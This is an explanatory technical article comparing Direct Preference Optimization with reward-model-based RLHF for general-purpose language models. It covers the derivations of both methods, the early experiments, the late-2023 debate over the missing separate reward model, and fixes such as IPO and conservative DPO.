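# Is DPO weaker than reward-model training for general-purpose language models?

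## Training a language model on preferences with a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. In its classic form, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these two stages into one that needs no separate reward model. This method, DPO, is simpler and takes less compute, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the simplification makes the resulting models worse.

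### Policies and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. The probability of a whole response to a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training the policy shifts probability from some responses to others.

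Pre-training on web text teaches a model to continue documents rather than to help the person who typed the prompt. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, this step used about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

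Good answers take a lot of work to write, though, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct text that a model could copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore label *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In one pair from the survey, the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose that answer. The label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

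About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Two labellers agreed on the same comparison about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, with a layer that has a single output. The resulting network takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters.

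Nobody has labelled the responses with numbers, so the training needs some link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of one response winning depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either response. If they differ by 1, the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

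Only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. The scale has no natural zero, so developers set one by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

Fitting the model means choosing $\phi$ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. The loss is

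$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs. A pair with the chosen response ahead by 1 contributes 0.31 to the loss. If the chosen response trails by 1, the contribution is 1.31. Training therefore works hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round.

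Reward models can be difficult to train. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking share responses. They fixed this by keeping all pairs for a prompt in the same batch. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, because training a larger one could be unstable.

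To test how well the reward model predicts people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agree with one another, so the reward model had learnt something that carried over to new people, at least those from the same pool of contractors. However, Bradley–Terry in this form assumes that all annotators share one underlying scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in annotators' values or expertise can bias the reward.

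### Optimising the policy against it

The second stage looks for a policy whose responses score well without straying far from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

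Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the responses are sampled from the policy being trained. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward.

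InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, so a response loses one point of reward when its log-probability is 50 higher than under the reference policy. For a 100-token response, this happens if each token becomes roughly 1.65 times as probable. A one-point advantage in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, so the policy can move quite far from the reference policy for a modest gain.

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest, even if that score is high only because the reward model is wrong. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

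Sampling a response means picking discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Instead they use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round of PPO, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and the update makes tokens more probable where the result beat the estimate and less probable where it fell short. PPO also limits the size of each step. With InstructGPT's settings, once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value at the start of the round, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The next round uses newly sampled responses. InstructGPT's training used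 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt.

This method takes a lot of compute because training involves four networks (policy, reference policy, reward model and value function) and the policy has to generate text throughout. Stiennon and colleagues report that fine-tuning a summariser of 6.7 billion parameters this way took about 320 GPU-days.

### Scoring what no annotator saw

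A reward model adds expense, but it can score any response to any prompt with no further human labour. InstructGPT's second stage depended on this, because none of its 31,000 prompts came with a human label and the policy generated the responses during training. A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for instance, developers draw $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score.

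A reward model's scores can stay accurate on data somewhat different from its training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). Both tasks are still summarising, so they are fairly similar. The larger model also favoured long summaries too much. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model ranked the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people did so 76.4% of the time.

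Errors like this matter more once a policy is trained to maximise the scores. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each optimised harder than the last against an early reward model, and had people compare the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

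Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. The gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(a - b \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline.

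However, more data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted curves in which the peak gain in gold reward follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this range, a 500-fold increase in data raises that square root by only 40%.

Gao and colleagues found that, in their set-up, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and acted much like stopping training early. This doesn't fit well with the usual argument for the penalty, though they caution that the result could depend on their particular settings.

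### Offline and online training

*Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses that exist before training begins. *Online* training uses responses sampled from the current policy, so the training data change as the policy changes. PPO is online. DPO in its original form is offline, and its signal comes from text that earlier or other models generated, as Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, explains. (Older papers can mislead here. Stiennon and colleagues describe their own work as "offline", but they mean that they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches. Their PPO training sampled fresh responses as usual.)

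Two-stage training usually combines a fixed set of human labels with new responses generated during the second stage. The reward model connects the two by scoring the new responses. Plain DPO uses neither a reward model nor new responses, so an experiment that compares it with PPO changes at least two things at once, and a difference in the results does not show which one caused it.

### What counts as general use

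Much of the early evidence on preference training comes from narrow tasks. For example, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for the single task of summarizing Reddit posts. Every prompt was a post, every response was a summary of fewer than 48 tokens, and the criterion was how faithfully the summary conveyed the post. Test posts came from the same source as training posts, so the preference data covered more or less everything the policy would be given.

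In a *general-use setting*, the model serves as a broad assistant, and the preference data cover only some of its prompts and tasks. Of the prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into early InstructGPT models, 45.6% were for open-ended generation, 12.4% for open question answering, 11.2% for brainstorming, 8.4% for chat and 4.2% for summarisation, the only task in the Reddit test. More than 96% of the data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet people also use assistants for code and in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues report, as a qualitative observation, that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

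Success on standard tasks may not carry over to the mix of prompts that customers send. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. The models differed in training data as well as method, so the comparison is weak evidence about reward models themselves. It is still a reason to be careful about judging DPO on summarisation alone.

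Is a general-purpose assistant worse when developers train it directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model to score new prompts and responses? If so, how much of the gap is due to the missing reward model, and how much to other differences between the methods, such as the lack of fresh samples?

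## May 2023: DPO merges reward learning and policy training

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of RLHF, and most "aligned" models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course. DPO let these groups do without a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived a formula for the best policy under the objective that PPO optimises, then used it to turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself.

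### Deriving the loss

For a given prompt, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

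This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing by their sum $Z(x)$ fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

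The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, the reference probability of each response is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Earlier researchers had already derived this formula. It is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

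$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we know the best policy for some reward function, we can therefore read the reward off it, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\Big] - \Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\Big]\right)$$

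The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel, and with them goes the only part that nobody could compute. What remains is a formula for annotators' choices in terms of two policies. (The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.)

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log-ratio |
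|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

Dividing the fourth column by its sum, $Z = 1.733$, gives the best policy. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference probability. Each log-ratio is $\log Z = 0.550$ below the reward, so the log-ratios differ by the same amount as the rewards, which is 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C. Someone who saw only the two policies could therefore work out that annotators will prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time.

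The value of $\beta$ controls how far the best policy moves from the starting policy. With the same rewards, A's probability is 0.535 when $\beta = 10$, which is close to where it started, and 0.919 when $\beta = 0.5$.

### The loss and its gradient

In training, the best policy is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place. Each response then has an *implicit reward*,

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

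and DPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the observed labels become as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score $r_\phi$. Computing it requires only the probabilities of two existing texts under two networks, whereas PPO uses four networks. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities before training starts, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

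The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference of two gradients at the end points the update towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward and close to 0 when the chosen response already has a much higher one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

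The weight also brings training to a stop. Once the policy in the example reaches 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, a label for A over B has a weight of 0.27 and a label for B over A has 0.73. Annotators pick A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, so the two pushes cancel on average. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

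The $\beta$ outside the brackets scales the step, and the $\beta$ inside the implicit reward converts log-ratios into reward. To express a reward difference of 1, the two log-ratios have to differ by $1/\beta$. At the default setting in the DPO experiments, $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For a response of 100 tokens, that change could come from making each token about 10% more probable. Lambert adds that the dataset and $\beta$ together fix how far DPO's solution lies from the reference policy, while some developers who use reinforcement learning adjust the penalty during the run.

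### A reward model stored in the policy

DPO fits a reward function to the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss as reward-model training does, but it stores that function in the policy. The common claim that DPO learns no reward model is therefore inexact. The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Lambert considers this one of the most misunderstood points about the method. Anyone with both the trained policy and the reference policy can score a new response by subtracting its log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the trained policy, then multiplying the difference by $\beta$.

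Writing the reward in this form also doesn't rule out any preferences in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability and $\beta$ is positive, every reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form. The two differ only by a constant for each prompt, set so that the policy's probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550 rather than 1, 0 and −1, but both sets predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy.

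DPO lacks a reward model that is separate from the policy. Its implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one per token, rather than a single score for the whole response, and it is computed from the same weights that generate the text. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls explicit reward models "global" and implicit ones "local". Changing a local model's score for a response also changes how likely the policy is to write that response.

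DPO also leaves nothing for a second stage to do, because the trained policy is by construction already the best policy for its own implicit reward. In theory, running PPO against that reward would not change the policy. Plain DPO therefore has no step like InstructGPT's second stage, which could use unlabelled prompts.

### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and two-stage training aim at the same policy. Whether they arrive at it depends on several further assumptions:

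- Annotators choose according to Bradley–Terry, with one underlying reward function. Classic reward models usually make this assumption too, so if it is false both methods are wrong.
- The policy network can represent $\pi^*$, a condition called realisability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) names this as the key assumption behind DPO's design. The derivation optimises over all possible distributions, while a real network can only represent some of them.
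- The explicit reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. Developers often use the same architecture for both, but a single score read off at the end of a response and a sum over its tokens are different functions of the weights.
- The preference pairs cover the responses that the policy might give.
- Training runs all the way to the optimum, in DPO as well as in both stages of RLHF. A finite number of gradient steps only gets close.

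Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training return the same policy if the reward functions match, the model can represent the best policy and optimisation is exact. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, so with scarce data both methods could return the same wrong policy. Coverage still affects whether that policy is good.

Suppose that annotators in the three-response example only compare A with B. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B at about 4.5 to 1, but it does not fix the probability of C. A policy that gives A 0.392, B 0.087 and C 0.521 has the same loss as the best policy, even though it makes C, the worst response, the most likely. A, the chosen response, is also less probable than it was under the reference policy, a side effect that Lambert notes in real DPO runs.

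In a real network, what happens to C depends on how the model generalises from A and B. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would also have to extrapolate C's score. But PPO computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which include C, whereas DPO's loss has no term for C. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that for bounded rewards DPO needs data covering every response any policy could give, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only near the reference policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) expresses doubt that a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for the strongest models, so coverage is hardest to achieve in general-purpose use.

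Two other papers question the equivalence, but they are less convincing as objections to the derivation. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds the condition that the reference policy must not favour rejected responses so strongly that the best policy still favours them. That is a real worry, but the algebra above holds whether or not this condition is met, and the condition seems to be about whether the shared target is a good one. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) claims that DPO converges to a different distribution from $\pi^*$. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the pairs cover all responses and the policy can take any form, then $\pi^*$ is the only policy that minimises the expected loss, so the claim can only apply where one of these conditions fails.

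### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) was trained to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings, so the researchers knew the true reward. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and compared the reward each policy achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores instead of a learnt reward model.

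That last comparison is the most informative about where a gap comes from. PPO had a perfect reward model and still did worse, so the difference must lie in the optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trace PPO's instability to $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in DPO. Subtracting it from the reward does not change which policy is best, but without the subtraction the updates can be very noisy. PPO has to estimate something like this term with a value function, which can be hard to train.

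The summarisation task used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was much more stable. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-$n$ sampling with an explicit reward model. The researchers had barely tuned $\beta$, so they thought these figures might understate DPO's performance.

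A four-point lead from one judge is small, and GPT-4's judgments changed with the prompt. In a direct comparison between DPO at temperature 0.25 and PPO at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to choose the one that better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also called for conciseness. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time in a sample of 272, where chance would typically shift the result by about 3 points. So people seemed to like DPO's summaries somewhat more, although two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

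The dialogue task is closest to general use. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations with an AI assistant on topics from astrophysics to relationship advice, each ending in two answers, one marked as preferred. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the preferred answers in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers.

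However, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare DPO with. They tried a publicly available one trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, and DPO matched or beat it. This does compare DPO with an explicit reward model, since a reward model trained on the preference data picks the best of the 128 responses. But it provides little evidence of what a well-tuned PPO run would have achieved, and the test prompts came from the same source as the training data.

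### What the paper left open about generalisation

In the only experiment outside the training distribution, Rafailov and colleagues had the two policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's summaries beat the ones that came with the articles 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. Both did far worse than on Reddit, though stronger reference summaries may explain part of the drop.

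This result goes against the idea that a separate reward model helps a policy generalise. PPO even had extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO cannot use. But DPO was already ahead on Reddit, so PPO may have been the weaker run from the start. Summarising news is also fairly close to summarising Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues called the result "initial evidence" that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies.

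Rafailov and colleagues left several questions open. They had not tried DPO on larger models. Performance on the dialogue task dipped slightly late in training, and they wondered whether this was over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had measured with explicit reward models. They also asked whether a DPO policy could label new responses itself and so make use of prompts without human labels, as PPO does. They said a more comprehensive study was needed of how DPO generalises outside its training distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

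## Late 2023: the objection that DPO lacks a reward model

For several months after the DPO paper, few people had a strong DPO model. Nathan Lambert recalls that it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Zephyr-β then showed good results with 7 billion parameters, and in November the Allen Institute for AI scaled DPO to 70 billion with Tülu 2. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, wrote in his lecture slides *Life after DPO* (2024) that this model started the debate between DPO and PPO "for real".

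### How critics put it

Lambert described the objection in *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post on his newsletter Interconnects. Critics told him that DPO was not strong in general use because it optimises the policy without first learning an explicit reward model. DPO learns the policy and an implicit reward from the same pairs, whereas the second stage of classic RLHF uses a different distribution of text. Lambert thought this did not sound like a huge leap in practice, but many experts he had talked to saw a fundamental mathematical limitation that conflicts with how RLHF works at scale.

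He also gave a more practical reason why a separate reward model might help. He argued that PPO succeeds when the reward model is general and slightly underfitted, meaning that its training stops before it matches every label in its data. The policy then has fewer quirks to exploit. Building a broad enough dataset for such a model costs millions of dollars, and open developers had mostly not done it. If he is right, PPO could have a real advantage in general use that doesn't show up in comparisons on small public datasets.

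Lambert suggested testing the objection with a two-phase version of DPO. Developers would run DPO once, save a copy of the model, and use that copy's implicit reward to train the policy further. A fully trained DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. With the same reference policy and $\beta$, the second phase could therefore help only by adding new prompts or responses, or by making up for incomplete training in the first phase.

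In December, Lambert followed up with *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, also on Interconnects, and listed his open questions about DPO in order of importance. At the top was whether stable, scalable RLHF needs reward-model training to be separate from policy training. The leading labs clearly kept them apart, he said, based on many conversations, and DPO makes that impossible. The other questions were:

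- Does DPO's implicit reward behave like the single score from a standard reward model?
- Does DPO have an advantage when another model, such as GPT-4, labels the pairs? Lambert put human agreement on general chat and reasoning tasks at about 70% and GPT-4's at 80%.
- Will developers want to collect preferences in other formats? A reward model could learn from the new format and PPO could proceed as before, while DPO would need a new derivation, which might not exist.
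- Can developers turn other scores, such as the results of running code or a toxicity rating, into useful preference pairs for DPO?
- How does DPO make up for the feedback that PPO gets from generating and scoring new responses?

Lambert added that each question had a flip side that could turn out to be a strength of DPO.

### The exchange with DPO's authors

By then the argument had moved to Twitter, and Lambert's post lists the main contributions with dates. On 21 November, Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, restarted it by calling DPO "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data". He argued that DPO has no exploration and no reward. PPO can find a good answer unlike anything in the preference data and reinforce it, whereas DPO is limited to its fixed set of responses.

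That difference is real, but PPO's exploration has limits too. The policy tries new responses, but the reward model usually stays fixed during this stage, so training adds no new information about people's preferences. If the reward model overrates an unusual response, exploration can lead the policy to learn that mistake. How much exploration helps therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses that annotators never saw.

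Three of DPO's authors responded over the next two weeks. On 24 November, Eric Mitchell posted a one-page note with modifications to DPO that strengthen its regularisation, which keeps a policy near the reference policy. On 27 November, Rafael Rafailov set out intuitions for how DPO works and listed experiments that researchers should run in the open before declaring either algorithm better. On 1 December, Archit Sharma posted win rates for DPO and two variants on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and all three scored about the same. The next day, Mitchell added that responses had become shorter in his runs, although people expected preference training to make them longer.

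None of these replies, at least in Lambert's summary, tested DPO against a method that samples new responses. Mitchell's note and Sharma's win rates addressed a different criticism, from a theory paper.

### When one response always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) considered the case where annotators always prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred response's chance of winning approaches 1 as the reward gap grows but never reaches it, so only an infinite gap can explain a response that always wins.

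Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the losing response's probability under the policy that minimises DPO's loss.

| Share of comparisons the winner wins | Reward gap | Loser's probability, $\beta = 1$ | Loser's probability, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.445 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.387 |
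| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.334 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 10$, the KL penalty keeps the losing response's probability at about a third even when the winning response takes 99.9% of comparisons. At 100%, the losing response's probability drops to zero for any finite $\beta$, because the reward gap is infinite and remains so when divided by $\beta$.

Preferences this one-sided are the norm in datasets, even if they may be rare among people. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every recorded preference is unanimous. Azar and colleagues point out that the opposite case is also common, since a response that appears only once or twice may never win. DPO then pushes its probability towards zero, however likely it is under the reference policy.

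The optimal reward gap is also infinite for a separate reward model, but in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the gap finite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference policy. If the gap is 3, for example, the best policy gives the loser a probability of 0.047 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.426 when $\beta = 10$, so $\beta$ matters again. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

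This is the clearest mathematical version of the objection, but it doesn't show that two-stage training is better in principle. Azar and colleagues also prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, even if annotators' choices don't follow Bradley–Terry. And if developers fully trained an explicit reward model on one-sided data, its reward gap would grow without limit too. Two-stage training avoids this because developers stop training the reward model early, and they can also stop DPO early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

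Real DPO runs also stay well short of the limit, because a pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.7% by the time its implicit-reward gap reaches 5. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot fit each pair in isolation the way the example assumes.

The values of $\beta$ that developers use also make the contrast less sharp. At DPO's default of $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of only 3 divides the losing response's odds by $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion. An underfitted reward model therefore still lets the policy move a long way, although the policy should stop at a definite point.

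### IPO and other repairs

Azar and colleagues proposed a fix that needs no reward model. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that generated the data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no response can earn an infinite reward. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the resulting loss in terms of implicit rewards:

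$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and the rejected response widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of ½ and rises beyond it. In the example with two responses, IPO leaves the one that always loses with a probability of 0.378 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.488 when $\beta = 10$. When $\beta = 0.1$, its probability is 0.007, so developers can still train a nearly deterministic policy.

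Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three responses, comparing each pair once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They left training language models to future work.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) modifies DPO by assuming that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, a response that wins every recorded comparison counts as winning 90% of them. The best reward gap is then 2.2 rather than infinite, and the first row of the table shows the loser's probability.

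*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference policy. DPO has the same weakness, and *C2-DPO* (2025) reports that this kind of training can reduce the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, even to zero.

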